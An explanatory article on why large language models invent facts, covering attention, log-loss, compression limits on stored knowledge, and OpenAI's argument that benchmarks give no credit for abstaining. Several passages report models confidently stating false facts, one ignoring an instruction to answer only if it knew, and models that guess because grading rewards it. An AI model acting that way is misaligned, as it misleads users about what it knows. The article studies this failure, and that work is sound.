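# Why large language models invent facts: information compression, prompt order and missed details

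## Prompts, predictions and invented facts

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word-part that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini build their answers by repeating that step. Some answers contain plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong dates when staff asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the company's paper on the subject.

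One explanation for invented facts has spread well beyond the research literature. *Researchers Uncover Reasons for Hallucinations from Generative AI*, a news item from the University of Maine at Augusta, summarizes it, drawing on a 2025 paper by Leon Chlon and two colleagues. In this account, models compress information imperfectly, give too little weight to important details near the end of a prompt or miss them entirely, and fill the gap with guesses. Each step involves a different part of how a model works, so this section first describes that process.

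### One prompt, step by step

A user might give a language model this prompt: "Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics. The surfing was in Tahiti. Where did the events take place?" The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the stages that turn such a prompt into an answer. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each an index number. The network then replaces each number with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token in later calculations.

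The embedding of "Tahiti" is the same wherever the word appears, so the network also needs a positional encoding, which marks each token's place. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain the simplest version in their chapter on the transformer, the standard design for language models. The network adds a second list of numbers to the embedding, and each position has its own list. More complex schemes represent the distance between two tokens instead, often inside the attention calculation.

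Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From each token's numbers the network computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to sum the values:

output at position *i* = Σ α*ᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*, summed over all *j* ≤ *i*

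Here *vⱼ* is the value at position *j*, and α*ᵢⱼ* is the attention weight that position *i* puts on it. The condition *j* ≤ *i* is the causal mask, which limits each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. The network enforces the mask by setting the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. So the network processes "Tahiti" without any information from the question that follows, but it can use the whole prompt when it processes the question mark at the end.

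The layer adds the output of attention to the numbers the token already had, which a residual connection carries forward unchanged. A feedforward network then works on each position separately and adds its own result. A model stacks from 12 to 96 or more of these layers, and each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Within the stack, only attention moves information between positions, so whatever "Tahiti" contributes to the answer has to pass through attention, either directly or through tokens in between.

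At the top, the network converts the numbers at the last position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives a simplified example with four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95.

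The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. Suppose the first choice in the Olympic example is "Paris". If the next token is a full stop, the answer ends without mentioning Tahiti, but if it is "and", the answer can still include it. Nothing in this basic loop checks the growing sentence against the prompt or facts about the world.

The context window is the longest stretch of text a model can process at once, and the model does not use anything beyond it. A prompt also does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training that store what the model has learned. (Attention weights are different, because the network computes them afresh for each text.) Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever a prompt supplies is lost when the conversation ends.

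### Log-loss and KL divergence

The first and largest stage of training adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the next token better. The penalty is the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for 0.5 and 4.6 nats for 0.01, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

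Suppose that in texts like the example, "and" follows "Paris" 70 percent of the time and a full stop follows 30 percent of the time. A model has the odds the wrong way round and gives "and" a probability of 0.3. Its average log-loss is

0.7 × (−ln 0.3) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.7) ≈ 0.95 nats.

A model with the right odds would still pay 0.61 nats, because the next token really does vary. The difference is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the extra log-loss paid for predicting with one probability distribution when another is true:

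KL = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.34 nats.

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and its value generally depends on which one is the true distribution. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the divergence is 0.51 nats if the predicted probability is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.5, but 0.37 nats if the two are swapped.

"True" in this formula means true of the text, even where the text is factually wrong. If three in ten of the pages that include a sentence get its ending wrong, a predictor with zero KL divergence gives the wrong version a probability of 0.3, and sampling produces it about three times in ten. The reader sees only the sampled token, so a name drawn with probability 0.4 looks the same as one drawn with probability 0.99.

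### False, unsupported or incomplete

The Olympic prompt allows several kinds of bad answer, and they go wrong in different ways.

| Answer | True of the world? | Supported by the prompt? | Missing from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, and Tahiti for the surfing | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Paris | Yes | Yes | Tahiti |
| Paris and Tahiti, with the sailing in Marseille | Yes | No, the prompt does not mention sailing | Nothing |
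| Paris, with the surfing in Biarritz | No | No, the prompt contradicts it | Tahiti |

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) distinguishes the two middle columns. A faithfulness hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the source, whether or not it is correct. A factuality hallucination is a false claim, whatever the source contains. The Marseille answer is only a faithfulness hallucination, because the sailing did take place in Marseille, while the Biarritz answer is both. If the first two sentences of the prompt were deleted, the Biarritz answer would still be false but would have no source to contradict.

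The two standards can conflict. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and a user who asks where they took place according to the document. "Paris" is factually correct, but they count it as a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, describe a similar case in which a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real one. A researcher who works on summaries would probably call that a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering probably would not. The paper traces this disagreement to the word's history. It first described machine translations that strayed from their source text, and later came to cover factual errors in general. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose stating, before counting hallucinations,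 what serves as the truth, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

Papers define the same technical labels differently. In older usage, an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source and an "extrinsic" one cannot be checked against it. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. For the questions here, it is safer to define a hallucination broadly, as a plausible statement by a model that is false or that the material it was given does not support.

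The one-word answer "Paris" is neither. It has a missed detail, which is information in the prompt that the answer does not use. Whether that matters depends on the task, since every summary leaves things out. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* studies computer-written instructions for patients leaving hospital, and therefore counts an omission only when the missing information was necessary for safe and effective care.

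In practice, users may complain more often about missed details than invented ones. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports written comments from ten physicians on 147 machine summaries of patient records. Missing information drew 46 comments, while hallucinated or erroneous information drew five. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note it covered. Another confused "moderate" with "severe" when describing a narrowed heart valve. These are counts of comments, not error rates, and the tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 with a window of only 8,192 tokens. A further 27 comments concerned technical limits, such as notes that did not fit. The imbalance still matters because a doctor can question a wrong severity in a summary but may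 not notice that a transplant assessment is missing.

### Two places where information can go missing

When the prompt contains no source, the answer depends on the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Training has to fit an enormous amount of text into them. Jurafsky and Martin report that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 37 tokens per weight. A fact that appeared once or twice may leave no usable trace.

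The other loss happens between the prompt and the answer. Even though "Tahiti" is in the prompt, the network can still produce an answer that does not reflect it. Putting a document in the prompt can therefore supply a fact that is missing from the weights, but it does not fix a model's failure to use the documents it gets.

Some recent models still have the second problem, though its severity varies widely. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test of questions about long documents, compares a model's answers when it receives only the pages containing the evidence with its answers when it receives three pages picked by a search step. When those three included all the right pages, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.9 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25.9. In 87 percent of these Gemini errors, the model cited the correct page but took the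 wrong value from it. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models in small artificial worlds where every fact is on record, found that the leading models made nearly no errors about what they could observe directly, but still made errors when relying on memory or working out what would happen next.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The popular explanation needs three separate things to be true.

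A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lost a detail in its prompt, because the model might have failed the question under any conditions. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tests for this loss by comparing a model's answers when it gets the evidence alone, the evidence inside the full context, and no evidence. In the paper's controlled synthetic tasks, evidence that was often sufficient alone helped much less inside a long context. Its main warning is that final accuracy, the presence of the right passage in the prompt, and a citation of that passage each fail to show how much the evidence still helps in the full context.

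The explanation also holds only if the loss depends on where the detail was in the prompt. A clean test of this moves one detail and keeps everything else the same. Making the prompt longer is not a clean test, because it adds distractors (text that does not contain the answer) as well as shifting positions. The test works best with exchangeable evidence, whose order should not affect the answer, such as the first two sentences of the Olympic prompt but not the steps of a recipe. Many experiments have found that models use information near the start of a prompt (primacy) and near the end (recency) better than information in the middle. Where that pattern holds, the last lines are among the safer places for a detail, contrary to the popular version of the explanation.

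Finally, the model must guess rather than abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI sorts responses to a question with one right answer into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. A missed detail can lead to any of these, even an accurate answer, because the model's weights may hold the fact anyway. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 failures by small models that had been given the passage containing the answer. At the largest size, 7 billion parameters, 61 percent of failures were text with no meaningful connection to the passage, but 24 percent were refusals, in which the model missed the detail but invented nothing. Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" only when a model's internal picture of the world is wrong, and not when a model has learned to sound sure despite its uncertainty. Better information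 might correct the first problem but not the second.

### Why attention weights do not show use

Looking up how much attention weight "Tahiti" received might seem like a shortcut around this testing, since the network computes a weight for every token it may draw on.

In the attention formula, a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, so a large weight on a value close to zero adds almost nothing. Other heads and later layers can cancel what the token does add, and the residual connection carries the rest of the representation past the layer whatever the weights are. The weight also applies to a position rather than a word, and after a few layers the numbers at the position of "Tahiti" include information from the tokens before it.

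*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarises work by Jain and Wallace, who found very different patterns of attention that produced equivalent predictions. Their critics replied that attention can offer one explanation among several. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which increased the attention on those tokens by 16 to 24 percent. Two of the four models showed no benefit, one showed early signs of harm, and the fourth had mixed results that roughly cancelled out. This shows that more attention need not change what a model does. It does not rule out that attention to evidence matters, because the models were small, the boosted tokens were not evidence passages, and Dangal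 and Shakya confirmed the increase only at short range.

Attention weights can still serve as clues. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses them to estimate how deleting parts of a prompt would change the output. The estimates are competitive with those of a method that makes the deletions for each example, which requires far more computation, but the weights miss effects that arise from combinations of tokens.

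The more direct measure is influence, which is how much the output changes when the token at a given position changes. One test is to replace "Tahiti" with "Fiji" in the prompt and run the model again. If the answer switches to Fiji, the word in that position had an effect. If the answer is still Tahiti, it probably came from the weights, however much attention the sentence about surfing received.

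## Facts lost when training data is compressed into weights

Researchers often call training a form of compression, and the word can mislead. A language model can help to compress a text without losing a single character, yet its weights alone hold only a small part of what the training text contained. (The 2025 paper by Chlon and two colleagues uses the word differently again, for compression across different orderings of the evidence in a prompt.)

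### Better predictions make smaller files

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain how a predictor becomes a compressor. Suppose two computers have copies of the same language model, and one sends the other a text. Both can compute the same probabilities for each next token, so a short code can stand for a likely token and a long code for an unlikely one. The ideal code length for a token with probability *p* is

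−log₂ *p* bits.

A token with a probability of one half ideally takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. A method called arithmetic coding comes within about two bits of the ideal total for a whole text. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, and repeats this within that part for each following token. In the paper's example, the letter A narrows the interval to 0–0.45, and an I after it narrows it to 0.09–0.36. The sender transmits a short binary number that identifies the final interval. Likely text leaves a wider interval, which takes fewer digits to identify. The receiver recovers the text by repeating the same divisions.

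The ideal total code length is the log-loss, measured in bits instead of nats. Training that lowers the log-loss therefore shortens the code, and the KL divergence is the number of extra bits the code needs because the probabilities are wrong.

Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia. This reduced the text to 8.3 percent of its original size, compared with 32.3 percent for the common program gzip. But decompressing the text also requires the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Including the model raises the total to about 14,000 percent of the original size.

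This compression loses no information, because the code corrects the model wherever its predictions are wrong. A chatbot has the weights but not the code, so when it gives the wrong date a high probability, it lacks the bits that would correct the error.

### How many bits a weight can hold

To measure how much information the weights store, researchers need text whose information content they can calculate. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people and chose their birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers at random. Each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. The researchers turned these details into short biographies with varied wording and used them to train networks with 1 million to 500 million weights.

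They then measured the log-loss on the names and attributes, ignoring the stock phrases around them. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so encoding one with no prior knowledge takes about 16 bits. If a trained network needs only 1 bit, it has stored the other 15. Adding up these savings and dividing by the number of weights gave a peak of about 2 bits per weight, and no network exceeded 2.3. Reaching that peak required the network to see each fact about 1,000 times during training.

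In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on strings of 64 random tokens. With 2,048 possible tokens, each string contains exactly 704 bits and has no pattern to learn. As the training set grew, the amount a network memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

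Each figure is sound for the task it measures, but the tasks differ. Morris and colleagues' networks only had to continue fixed strings. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had to connect a name with its attributes across many wordings, and anything they stored about the wording did not count. Neither paper measures how much of the gap between the figures comes from this difference. The number of bits stored per weight can also fall well below both figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and found about 0.78 bits per weight.

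| What the network had to store | Bits per weight | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Random token strings | about 3.6 | Morris and colleagues |
| Facts about invented people, each seen 1,000 times | about 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| The same kind of facts, each seen 100 times | about 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Facts seen 100 times, in training text that was seven-eighths junk | about 0.05 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
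| Random labels | about 0.78 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* |

The "junk" in the table consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared only once. It cut the storage of useful facts by a factor of 20. Junk that repeated the same few facts did not reduce storage, and a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. Web text also mixes useful facts with much that appears only once, so 2 bits per weight is probably optimistic for a real model.

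### Eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It could store 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) at 2 bits per weight, or 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) at 3.6 bits per weight. That is between 0.001 and 0.002 bits per token of training text.

The training text contains far more information than the weights can hold. Chinchilla's result on Wikipedia works out to about 0.66 bits per character, or 2.7 bits per token if a token averages four characters. If the rest of the training text were similar, 15 trillion tokens would contain about 40 trillion bits that even a strong model could not predict. That is roughly 1,400 to 2,500 times the capacity of the weights.

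Most of those bits concern the choice of words, though, and a model can do without them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion weights. The estimate is rough because they inferred it from word counts, but it suggests that a model is much more likely to lose obscure facts for lack of space than facts found in an encyclopedia.

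### Why rare facts go first

Log-loss adds up over every token of the training text, so storing a common fact reduces the total more than storing a rare one. If one 16-bit birth date appears 1,000 times and another appears twice, storing the first shortens the code for the training text by up to 16,000 bits and storing the second by up to 32, although both take up the same space in the weights.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) propose in *Predictable Confabulations* that models also lose facts through interference between concepts. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space with a limited number of dimensions. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions overlap, and reading out one concept also picks up interference from others. In a space of *N* dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so larger networks have less interference.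 More frequent facts have a stronger signal, so rare facts are the first to be lost in the noise.

They tested this by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50. A checking system compared the references with library records. Across 16 models of known size, the number of weights and the number of publications on the topic explained 60 percent of the variation in accuracy. The result fits the interference account, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out other explanations.

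*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found a similar pattern with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 models with published weights, accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name the field and one work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Newer models were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning. A model has to store facts such as the year a club was founded because it cannot work them out as it would the answer to an arithmetic problem.

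A model that gets a fact wrong in these tests may still have it stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. To see whether it could recall the fact, they gave it four questions, worded differently and asked in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they answered without intermediate reasoning.

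Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. The comparison between popular and rare facts is more informative, because rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be in the weights, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. So for facts found in Wikipedia, much of the knowledge a large model seems to have lost is still in its weights, though the more obscure facts in Li's test may be missing.

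### False recall begins when learning does

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process during training, again with invented biographies. Their network first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. Its performance then plateaued for a long time at the level of a predictor with no information about individuals, before it began to link names to attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

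During the plateau, the network formed the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the place where the attribute appears. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new network the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Making some people appear more often than others also shortened the plateau, but the network then learned about the rare people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better, leaving more knowledge in the weights.

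They also tested the network on people who had never appeared in its training data. Early on, its predictions for these strangers matched the general statistics, which were the best possible predictions. As soon as it started to learn about individuals in the training data, it began to give strangers specific attributes with too much confidence. The network had stored very little about individuals by then, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause of this overconfidence.

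Later training can also erase facts already stored in the weights. When the network began learning about new people, its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped only partly. The attention patterns stayed stable, and a small network with no attention showed the same collapse, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute most of the damage to changes in the feedforward layers.

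### A theorem about limited memory

Rate-distortion theory is the mathematics of how much memory a given level of accuracy requires. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) apply it to a system that has to tell true claims from false ones.

Out of *u* plausible claims, *n* are true. The system stores *B* bits of information about which ones they are. It later gives any claim a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainly true. Let μ*ₖ* be the distribution of its scores for true claims and μ*ₙ* the distribution for false ones. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

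- The true claims are a random selection with no pattern, and every other claim counts as false.
- The number of true claims grows without limit, while their share of all plausible claims, *n*/*u*, shrinks to zero.
- One function measures the error of a score on a true claim, and another does so for false claims. Errors are never negative, and perfect scores have no error. At least one score has a finite error on both kinds of claim. The error at any score is never above the limit of the errors at scores approaching it (a condition called lower semicontinuity).
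- In the limit, the average error is at most ε*ₖ* on true claims and at most ε*ₙ* on false ones.

The memory per true claim then satisfies

lim inf *B*/*n* ≥ min KL(μ*ₖ* ‖ μ*ₙ*),

with the KL divergence in bits. The minimum covers every pair of score distributions that meets the two error limits, and "lim inf" means that *B*/*n* cannot settle below this value as *n* grows. Guo and Li also prove that some systems reach the bound. Their analysis treats all claims of the same kind alike, which they show does not weaken the result.

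The bound has a striking consequence when log-loss measures the errors and both error limits are above zero but low enough to require some memory. The most economical system gives every true claim the same high score. It gives most false claims a score of zero, but a fraction *q* of them get the same high score as the true ones. The memory this takes is

log₂(1/*q*) bits per true claim.

A rough analogy is a system that can store only a short fingerprint of each true claim. With 10 bits per claim, about one false claim in 1,024 matches a stored fingerprint by accident, which makes it indistinguishable from a true one. With 2 bits, one in four does. Expressing the uncertainty through intermediate scores instead would take more memory for the same average error.

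Even a low false-match rate produces many false matches when there are many false candidates. If one person's 67,200 possible birth dates were separate claims, a false-match rate of 1 in 1,024 would leave about 66 wrong dates with the same score as the right one. Reducing that number to about one would take 16 bits, as many as storing the date itself.

A stricter threshold rejects more false claims but also more true ones, because it cannot separate claims with the same score. With 2 bits per claim, a system that accepts every true claim must also accept at least 25 percent of the false ones. If it may reject half of the true claims, that minimum falls to about 1.6 percent. To accept no false claims, the system would need unlimited memory or would have to reject every claim.

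Guo and Li trained small networks to recognize 15,145 random strings of letters. Some strings outside the list scored as high as strings on it, and the information in the scores exceeded the theoretical minimum by about 12 percent. When they fine-tuned a 2-billion-weight model on book numbers and random IDs, the excess was 14 to 22 percent. Training that placed more emphasis on recognizing true items also increased false acceptances.

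These experiments support the theorem in the setting it describes. But the networks were trained on labeled examples of false claims and only had to score claims, whereas a chatbot learns mostly from unlabeled text and has to produce an answer. Facts that appear only once in that text create a separate statistical problem, which the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes a closed list of truths.

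### The blurry image and the photocopier

In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the writer Ted Chiang (2023) compares a language model to an image file that has discarded detail to save space. He also describes a compression error that is harder to notice than blur. In 2013, a German construction company copied a floor plan on a Xerox photocopier. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one image for labels that looked alike and printed it three times. Chiang argues that hallucinations are also compression errors, and that they look as sharp as the correct parts of the output.

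Chiang's comparison of language models to compressed images accurately describes the loss of detail and the difficulty of spotting errors, but it fits less well in other ways. How often a fact appears in the training data largely determines whether a model retains it, whereas image compression doesn't usually keep a detail because it appears in many other pictures. Chiang also compares the model's guesses to image software filling in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbors. But when a model is asked for a birthday it did not retain, it assigns probabilities to many dates, and the program picks one instead of averaging them.

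The most important difference between a photocopier and a language model is that the model can produce details that had no counterpart in the original. A photocopier can garble a room label only if the plan has one. Zucchet and colleagues' networks confidently gave attributes to people who were absent from the training data, so compression had no original detail to damage.

A system that has lost details can handle the gap in different ways. The copier's software could have flagged every label it reused, or left a blank, and a language model could decline to answer when it has no reliable record. Guo and Li's theorem shows that recognizing what is on record also takes memory, but it need not take much. If a model answered questions only about people whose names it recognized, 10 bits per name would be enough for it to mistake only about one unfamiliar name in 1,000 for a familiar one. That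 would add about a fifth to the 47.6 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li count for each invented person.

Limited storage can explain why a model has no record of a birthday, but not why it states a wrong one instead of abstaining. Zucchet and colleagues' networks had some of the information needed to abstain. They were overconfident about people absent from their training data, but less confident on average than about people included in it.

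## Why models guess instead of declining to answer

A model may guess even when the prompt explicitly allows it to decline. In May 2025, the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, although the prompt had told it to respond only if it knew the answer.

Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, who describe this test in an OpenAI paper, attribute guessing to both how models learn and how developers grade them. Learning to predict text leads to some false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true. Developers then compare models on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, so they have little reason to train models to stop guessing.

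### Writing answers is harder than checking them

The mathematical part of the paper concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid. If nothing in the training data separates true birthdays from false ones, for example, a model will do badly at the simpler task. They prove that it will then also write false statements, unless its probabilities are badly out of line with the training text.

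The plausible statements on a subject are divided into a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of errors. The base model assigns each statement a probability, and its error rate *e* is the total probability of the statements in *E*. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, which would probably raise the error rate further.

Now imagine a quiz. Half of its items come from the training distribution, and the other half are random errors, all equally likely. A simple rule turns the base model into a judge. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, the rule labels it valid, and otherwise false. If *m* is the share of wrong labels, then

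*e* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The fraction |*V*|/|*E*| is small when erroneous statements far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training distribution. A version with prompts has the same form, but its fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous ones.

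The proof counts the wrong labels on each side of the threshold. Above it, they are errors that the rule labels valid. Each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the quiz, but the model produces it with more than twice that probability, since the threshold is 1/|*E*|. At or below the threshold, the wrong labels belong to valid statements. If these make up a share *b* of the training distribution, they make up *b*/2 of the quiz. By the definition of δ, the model gives everything on this side a total probability of at least *b* − δ. Valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that, because none has a probability above 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *b* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, falls on errors. Adding the two sides gives the inequality.

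For a single birthday, there are 365 possible statements, one valid and 364 false. A model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels them all false. Those labels are wrong for every valid item, or half the quiz, so *m* is 0.5. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, almost exactly the model's real error rate of 364/365.

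A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the inequality allows for this through δ. If the training text always gives the date, this model puts all its probability on a response that never appears in the text, so δ is 1 and the lower bound on the error rate falls below zero.

Training on log-loss works against that escape. Kalai and colleagues show that scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together changes the log-loss at a rate equal in size to δ, so whenever δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense, like a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches the share of days on which it rains. A base model learns to state dates about as often as its training text does, whether or not it has learned the correct dates.

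The result extends beyond obscure facts. Older language models called trigram models predicted each word from only the two before it. A trigram model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong half the time, however much text it was trained on. Likewise, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly answered 1.

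### Facts that appear only once

To turn the inequality into a prediction about birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face a question whose answer was not in its training data. Their method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a sample contains ten birthday notices: six for Albert Einstein, two for Marie Curie and one each for two strangers. Two of the ten notices are for people who appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next notice is for someone new is 2 in 10.

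For a person who never appeared with a date, the training data says nothing about which date is right. The proof can therefore treat the date as if someone chose it at random after training had finished. However the rule labels the possible dates, its expected error on that person's part of the quiz is one half, no better than tossing a coin. So 2*m* is at least roughly the share of questions about new people, and that share is close to the singleton rate *sr*, the fraction of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With *N* training examples, and with "I don't know" counted as a valid response, the bound is

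*e* ≥ *sr* − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

with a probability of at least 99 percent. It assumes that the answers to different questions are random and unrelated, and that there is only one way to write each.

In the paper's simplified version, if 20 percent of the birthday examples are singletons, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday questions. The full formula has correction terms that lower this minimum, especially in small samples. With a δ of zero, the minimum error rate is about 8 percent for a million examples and about 19 percent for a billion.

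Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that remembers every date in its training data, including the singletons, and still makes errors at nearly the singleton rate, because it picks random dates for people it has never encountered. The singletons only indicate how many such people there are. The argument does not assume that models forget what they have seen once or that their storage is limited, so a model with unlimited memory would face the same bound.

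Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already linked hallucinations to facts that appear only once in the training data, but its framework did not include prompts or the option of abstaining. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this framework also counts anything the source of the training documents could contain as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 paper can define errors as falsehoods only because it assumes that the training data contains none.

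### A test on which guessing never loses

Despite the theorem, a finished chatbot need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it had a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. After the first stage of training, developers train models further to make them useful assistants. This further training could in principle teach models to decline to answer, but the paper argues that the standard tests discourage declining.

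Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while declining earns zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that guessed on 3,650 such questions would score about ten points more than one that declined them all. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

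They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, and at *t* = 0.9 it costs nine. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula makes it 3.)

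| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty | At *t* = 0.5 | At *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 70 percent | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 95 percent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

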